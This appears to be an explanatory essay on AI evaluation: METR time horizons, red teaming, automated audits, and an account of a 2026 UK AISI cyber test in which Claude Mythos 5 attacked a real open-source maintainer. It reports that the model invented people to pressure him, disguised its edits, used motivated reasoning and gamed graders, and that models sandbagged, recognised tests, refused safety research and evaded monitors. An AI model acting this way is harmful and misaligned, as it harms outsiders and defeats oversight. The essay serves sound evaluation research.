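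1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For attempts of one hour and four hours, this is two hours.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt. Reviewers then look for attempts that cheated the marking program and correct their scores.
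3. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta(\log_2 t - \log_2 h)}}$$

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the length doubles. Suppose a model has a horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6. A one-hour task is three doublings shorter than 8 hours, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−1.8</sup>), or about 86%. A 32-hour task is two doublings longer, which gives 1/(1 + *e*<sup>1.2</sup>), or about 23%.

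*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that the time-horizon method is item response theory with human completion time in place of estimated difficulty. The demand scales in the previous section also set difficulty independently of the AI systems' results, but they use ratings instead of human time.

### From one hour to 27

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The resulting graph became famous. A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* called it "many people's first introduction" to the case for taking AI seriously.

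METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The first four rows below come from that revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, a METR researcher, had guessed in January that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
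| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the model failed few of METR's tasks, and METR needs many failures to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

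METR published results on new, harder tasks that November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

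A rough calculation gives a similar pace. An increase from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But METR measured the two horizons with different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether growth sped up during that period.

Models did less well on tasks that require judgement and have no quick way to check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

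One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check each answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too. A time horizon cannot easily include such tasks because the method requires a clear success or failure for every attempt.

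### Too few long tasks

Critics have complained since 2025 that the trend depends on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, then the most important range for the leading models. Most of those over two hours were cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that the confidence intervals are too wide to separate models that plainly differ in ability.

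METR accepts much of this. Its January revision increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals, and the November tasks are longer still. Such tasks are expensive to make because skilled people must spend days on each one to time it. According to a comment on the second critique, the original timings took researchers several years of combined work and were still incomplete.

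METR explains that the intervals show how much a model's horizon might change with an entirely new set of tasks. They don't directly show whether one model is better than another, because all the models face the same tasks, and an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. If one model solves nearly all the tasks another does, plus several more, we can be fairly sure that it is better at this kind of work, even if their intervals overlap.

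The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, mainly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models.

### Guessed times and the shape of the curve

METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact, but it often isn't. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measured time. The problem is worse for the 31 longest tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of them.

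*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a reanalysis that carried the uncertainty in human times through to the results, which widened the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

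The doubling time is more robust because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every task takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves, but the time between doublings stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR's times were right for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 27-hour ones, there would have been 3.75 doublings in those 20 months instead of 4.75, or one every 5.3 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause such an error.

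The curve is another source of uncertainty. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* notes that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a logistic curve, although it predicts results at least as well as the alternatives METR has tried. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) describes a mistake in the curve fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

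Nguyen and Fithian estimate from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human time. For most lengths, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumes, but between two and 30 minutes it hardly rises. Improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. So human time does not give equal-sized units either. This mostly affects how we interpret models from before 2025, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

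### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it to be how long an AI system can work unattended. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) also complains that many readers overstate the measurements' precision.

A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half of 27-hour tasks by definition, though some people take the figure to mean it can do such jobs reliably. In the worked example with an 8-hour horizon, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.6 hours. If the curve holds for much shorter tasks, the model reaches 99% at about two and a half minutes. METR reports 80% horizons, which were about five times shorter than the 50% ones in the original paper, but it does not report 99% horizons. Measuring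 those would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks a model handles well can therefore do much better than 50%.

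METR also warns against comparing its tasks with an experienced employee's work. The people it timed knew little about the code beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new recruit or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need far less time.

### Work outside the test

Most of METR's tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used other benchmarks to estimate horizons and check how far the trend extends. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. METR found no area where growth was clearly slower than exponential, though many of its estimates lie outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

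Even within software and AI research, real work seems to be much harder than the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. Naam's reconstruction gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

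Part of that gap comes from the reconstruction, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. Ho and colleagues found that the two measures agree well, with capability accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But in their formula, an error of only 0.2 units of capability roughly doubles or halves the horizon. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, it is around five and a half hours, far below Naam's 26.7 hours.

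Five and a half hours is still about 27 times OpenAI's internal figure and 36 times Google's. METR expects differences of this size. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, while most jobs involve other people and have goals that no program can score. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rate fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

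## Why are systems now tested for how they tend to behave?

METR knows in advance what each of its tasks requires, but the developer of a language model can't foresee who will use it or for what. The same model may answer medical questions, draft contracts and run commands on a company's computers, so nobody can write down the set of problems *M* or the weights *p* in the formal model from the first section.

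An agent can also do harm while completing its task. If someone tells it to fetch a file and it breaks into a stranger's computer to do so, a benchmark that checks only for the file will give the agent full marks.

### From averages to worst cases

Benchmarks usually report an average, whereas safety evaluators, as Burden and colleagues observe, more often look for the worst case.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. Its average score is 99.99%, but at a million conversations a day it gives such advice 100 times a day. An evaluator who picked ordinary conversations at random would need about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a single case. Trying the requests that seem most likely to go wrong is quicker. Testers can prove this way that a failure happens, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it. If they find nothing, they may not have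 been skilled or patient enough.

Harm depends on both what a model can do (its capability) and what it tends to do (its propensity). The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models, considers propensity much harder to test. Evaluators usually measure a capability by pushing the model to perform as well as it can, but they learn little this way about what it would do unasked.

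### Red teaming and questions written by models

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid people to red-team language models, and collected 38,961 attempts to make the models say something harmful. Models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew larger, while the other kinds showed no such trend. Human testers can follow up a promising line of attack, but they are slow and expensive, and they look for the harms they think of.

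Later that year, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write the tests. They asked a model for questions about a trait, such as the wish to avoid being shut down, along with the answers that would reveal it. Human checkers agreed with 90–100% of these answers. The method produced 154 sets of questions, far more than people could have written in the time. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, a habit known as sycophancy. More training on human feedback also made models express a stronger wish not to be shut down.

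Such questions are easy to score, but they record a model's answers about its conduct. In experiments in 2026, described below, UK AISI found that these answers can differ greatly from the model's actual behaviour.

### Dangerous capabilities

Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) that developers should test models both for dangerous capabilities and for the tendency to use them. The following year, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the capabilities of the company's Gemini 1.0 models in persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, reasoning about themselves, and "self-proliferation", the ability of a model to obtain money and computers and keep copies of itself running. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

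Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an association of AI developers, describes how companies now do this:

- In a relative assessment, they compare the new model with one that they already consider safe. If it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, it probably adds no biological risk.
- In a bottleneck assessment, they test for a skill whose absence stops most people from causing serious harm. If experts think novices fail at laboratory work, for example, testers check whether the model can guide a novice through it.
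- In a threat simulation, people work through a safe imitation of a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

The comparison takes little effort, but it can't show that a model is safe if the model is more capable than every earlier one. A bottleneck assessment can show this only if the experts have picked the right bottleneck. Threat simulations depend least on such assumptions, but they need many people and a lot of time. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, described earlier, resembled a threat simulation.

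Developers publish the results in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend), the model's welfare and the tests required by the company's own safety policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets out two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model had crossed the lower one because it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. The company also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

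The judgement is uncertain partly because models have saturated many of the formal tests for the higher threshold, so Anthropic relies more on red teaming and on trials with people. It also chooses the tests and interprets the results itself, though outsiders check some of its conclusions. For example, METR tested how far Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk was low.

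### One model audits another

A red team of people can hold only so many conversations. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that has language models do most of the work:

1. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as an AI agent that finds signs of fraud in its employer's accounts.
2. A model called the auditor invents the details. It writes the instructions to the model under test, plays the user, and makes up the results of any tools the model tries to use.
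3. The auditor reads each reply and decides what to try next. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and take a different line.
4. A third model, the judge, reads the finished transcript and scores it on a list of traits, such as deception, usually from 1 to 10.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenarios. The company now runs a similar but larger audit on new models. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with scores on roughly 30 traits. The auditor can also write the beginning of the tested model's reply to see whether the model continues bad behaviour or stops.

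All this depends on the judge. When Anthropic released Bloom, a related tool, in December 2025, its researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means it ranked the transcripts in the same order. With only 40 transcripts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. Rank correlation also doesn't measure how severe the judge is. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people did would have a perfect correlation but would report far more transcripts above a given limit.

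### The test of July 2026

In July 2026 a routine capability test at UK AISI accidentally became a propensity test. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models. To get the models' best performance, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

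On 28 July, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Of the 19 actions they counted, 17 were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. This is called a supply-chain attack because the code would have reached its target through someone else's software. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

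Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five. That rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

The set-up also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions made the problem appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone either, because UK AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. But these mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent did the same even when it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

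Anthropic only partly blamed the set-up. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". In the September system card, Anthropic had already raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

### Replaying the incident

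During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed they were part of a simulation, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When a conversation grows too long for a model to take in, software routinely replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 clarifications indicating in various ways that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary while another model made up the results of its actions, so that nothing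 reached the outside world. They also asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs out of 25. The investigators stress that even this plain prohibition didn't always work, but it had far more effect than facts from which the model should have drawn the same conclusion.

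When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, but plenty of human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited dates in 2026, even though the year was 2026. The investigators listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They admit that their evidence about the cause is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

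### A hundred new scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a freak, the same team used Petri to run 100 invented cybersecurity exercises on eight models. Each exercise had a permitted target, and the investigators recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to anyone else. They also read the models' written reasoning to see why those that stopped had done so:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
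|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
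| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models attacked an outsider at least once, so the July incident was not a one-off. Why a model did or didn't attack matters as much as how often it attacked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had an attack rate of 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no practical way to continue. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked, and OpenAI's two later models did. A low rate of misconduct is therefore reassuring only if the model was able to misbehave.

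GPT-6 Astra was tested before its public release. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the model attacked more often in the simulations than the earlier OpenAI models. Testing before release lets a company learn about such a tendency before outsiders are exposed to it, which did not happen with Mythos 5.

### How much do such tests establish?

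Open-ended tests can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. No benchmark before July tested whether a model would invent people to put pressure on a programmer. In other simulations, UK AISI had Claude models work as coding assistants inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models often refused to help with the research. Open-ended tests also examine a whole system at work, including its tools and its long record of failed attempts, whereas a questionnaire examines only its answers. The replays show that an evaluator who had only questioned Mythos 5 about the clarified situation would have thought it safe.

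Critics can reply that the scenarios are fiction and that models may treat them that way. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. This makes its 32% hard to interpret, although the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way. Järviniemi and colleagues answer that a model isn't excused by believing it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 said the same about a real person. They recommend counting misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model says that nothing is real.

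That answer works only for bad conduct. Good conduct in a simulation is less informative, because a model may behave well when it recognises a test. The newer Claude models suspected a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5 did, so the investigators cannot say whether the newer models' lower rates of bad conduct come from better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point. More realistic tests would help, but the July test, which was as realistic as possible, exposed real people to an attack. UK AISI has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

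Results can also depend on small choices of wording. When the investigators asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes but still attacked frequently. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between words and actions. Evaluators can address this by varying the wording and reporting the range of results, as in the replays. Using one fixed prompt would have produced a simpler result but made the conclusion less reliable.

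The graders are models too. In UK AISI's scenarios, Claude Opus 5 played the auditor, classified the results and was one of the eight models under test. Judges' bias towards their own answers, discussed earlier, matters less here than in judging writing style, because delivering malicious code is a fairly definite act. But a judge may accept the excuses in a transcript. In separate incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake connected it to the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's automatic monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of these cases, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. People can check a sample of the verdicts, but they need to look at the model's actions as well as its explanations.

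Finally, evaluators have no agreed way to measure misconduct. In the replays, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 frequently continued the attack, yet in the 100 scenarios their rates were 0% and 0.3%. The replays began with an attack already under way and counted preparation for the next step, while the scenarios began earlier and counted only attempts to deliver the code. So even in one kind of exercise, a model has no single rate of attacking outsiders. Comparing models under the same conditions is more reliable, and Mythos 5 performed worst in both experiments.

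Even a comparison between models may not carry over from one set of scenarios to another. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8. Part of the gap may be due to Opus 4.8 running out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs, as it might have attacked more often with more room. But UK AISI also wrote its scenarios after the incident, when it knew what to look for, an advantage Anthropic lacked in June.

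## What can testing behaviour alone not show?

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a 0% rate of attacking outsiders. They stopped short for different reasons, which UK AISI could learn only by reading the models' written reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the attack rates would have had no reason to trust one model more than the other.

### Block's machine

The best-known argument that the same behaviour can have very different causes comes from the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. It describes a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without any intelligence. Programmers first list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep those replies consistent, they might include only ones that a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would give. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds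 the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

The machine answers sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

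One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That makes (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, while the observable universe has roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even a table of 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10<sup>400</sup> entries.

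Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a counterexample to a definition only has to be logically possible. This works against anyone who defines intelligence as the capacity to answer sensibly. It matters less to an evaluator, who wants to know what good answers indicate about machines people can actually build. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes a reply that several critics had made to a similar argument. They held that if a program is small and fast and still converses well, we can explain its success only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but does not commit to it.

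Other philosophers deny that the table would be unintelligent, or that its inner workings would make it so. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that if a computer model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could convert that model into a table. Anyone who thinks the model has a mind would then need a reason to deny that the table has one. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, counts against its intelligence. An evaluator does not have to settle these disputes about what intelligence is to accept that a correct answer does not show how a system found it.

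Language models make this a practical problem, because their developers train them on much of the internet. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, propose assuming at first that a model only retrieves stored answers, like Block's machine, and then looking for evidence against that assumption. They take it seriously because neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn.

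New questions can show that a model is not just recalling stored answers. There are about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> pairs of ten-digit numbers. Google trained its PaLM 2 model on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Even if every token had been the answer to a different multiplication, the training data would have covered only one in 11 million of these pairs. A model that usually multiplies randomly chosen pairs correctly must therefore be calculating. This argument depends on a fact about training as well as on behaviour, because correct answers would not show that the model was calculating if it could have stored them all.

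A model may retrieve some answers and work out others, and its score does not show which are which. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. The network first memorised the training examples, then learned a general method, and finally lost the memorised answers. It answered the training examples correctly before and after the change, so an evaluator would have needed new examples, or a look inside the network, to notice it.

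### Why a failure does not show inability

Block also distinguished what a system is disposed to do from what it has the capacity to do. Someone who perfectly pretends to be stupid can still give intelligent answers. Evaluators face the same problem when a model fails a test, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt, more tools or more time. The effort they put into bringing out a system's best performance is called elicitation. If π<sub>*e*</sub> is a system in set-up *e*, and Φ is its score, then

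$$\text{capability} = \max_{e} \Phi(\pi_e) \ge \Phi(\pi_{e_0})$$

for whichever set-up *e*<sub>0</sub> the evaluator happened to use. A measured score is therefore a lower bound on what the system can do, provided that the system did not cheat, guess or see the answers beforehand.

The true figure can be far above the bound, as the effect of the harness on ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. The number of attempts also matters. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports UK AISI's results on a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30%, an evaluator who made only one attempt would see a failure 70% of the time, and one who made three would see only failures 34% of the time. An evaluator would need nine attempts to have at least a 95%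 chance of seeing a success.

The best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise records of tests. Earlier researchers had chosen five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, and found that a fixed set could understate a model's skill by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They chose the questions using a fifth of the records and checked them on other records. Otherwise, the best of many questions might have scored well by luck, and its score would not be a safe lower bound on the model's skill.

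Some apparent failures come from the answer key. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social, moral and common-sense judgement. They agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a test of whether remarks were supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than they would have by guessing. A model marked wrong on these benchmarks may have answered as most people would.

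A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Deliberate failure and inability can produce the same answers, so testers can't distinguish them from the score alone. They can check by training the model further on a few examples of the task. If its score then jumps, it probably had most of the skill already, since a few examples are rarely enough to teach a difficult skill. If the score stays low, inability is more likely but not proven. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't do something therefore has to show how hard the testers tried to get it to succeed.

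### Can models tell a test from real use?

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues published *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, the first systematic measurement of test awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and others from real use, and asked nine leading models which kind each one was. The best score was 0.83, meaning that the model would rate a test transcript as more test-like than one from real use 83% of the time. On transcripts of agents at work, the best score was 0.95. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

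Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 746 transcripts and 12 newer models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. They also found that all the models they checked tended to judge Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts to be real use, whatever the task, so the choice of whose transcripts to include can change which model appears most aware.

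Researchers in these experiments ask the model directly whether it is being tested, so they measure whether it can recognise a test when asked. It may notice less often unprompted. Some models mention being tested without being asked. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%.

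Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which explicit reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse when it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

A simple calculation shows how far awareness can distort a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 15% of real situations for tests. It will misbehave in 0.2 × 2% = 0.4% of tests but in 0.85 × 2% = 1.7% of real use, over four times as often. In general, if the model recognises a share *t* of tests and wrongly suspects a share *f* of real situations,

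$$\frac{\text{rate in tests}}{\text{rate in use}} = \frac{1 - t}{1 - f}$$

If the model can't distinguish tests from real use, *t* equals *f* and the test gives the right rate, but if it recognises every test, the test detects none of the behaviour it is meant to measure.

Good behaviour in a test that a model recognises does not show that the model will behave well in use. Bad behaviour in a test is still evidence that something is wrong, though its rate may be misleading. Success on a capability test also still counts, because suspecting a test does not give a model skills it lacks, although it may help the model to cheat. Two models can still be compared if they recognise tests equally often, but this was not true of Mythos 5 and the newer Claude models in UK AISI's scenarios.

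Developers have tried to make tests harder to recognise. In one method from OpenAI, which Li and colleagues describe, researchers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared this simulated use with real traffic and traditional tests for GPT-5.2, using three measures of awareness of being tested. The rates in simulated use were within 2.6 times those in real traffic, while those in traditional tests were substantially higher. The method is an improvement, but it does not fully disguise the test. When Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, models' ratings still depended on which company's model had written the original.

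The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, compares safety tests with ordinary use by how often the model mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in a test of attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, so low rates cannot prove that the tests were convincing.

UK AISI compares its tests with its own staff's coding sessions to find out whether the task or the surrounding software reveals that a model is being tested. Improving the software can remove clues there, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that clues in the task may be unavoidable. Many of the risks UK AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably do not yet give to models, so a well-informed model could reasonably suspect that any such request is a test. UK AISI also notes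 that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which its current tests might not catch.

### Conduct under rare conditions

There are too many possible inputs to test them all, which is also why Block's table could not be built. If there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible inputs of 100 words, evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of them. They have to guess which ones matter, and Casper and colleagues point out that such guesses often miss failures with unusual triggers.

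Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for conduct of this kind. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August it discovered that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

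Four cases in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, so a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of containing any of them. But among the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan, the rate was about one in 47,000. The behaviour required an unusual situation in which a supposed simulation had a real internet connection. Most of the 481 million transcripts gave Claude no comparable opportunity, so the lower rate doesn't measure its restraint. The conclusion that there were no other cases depends on the filter and on Claude's judgement of its own conduct.

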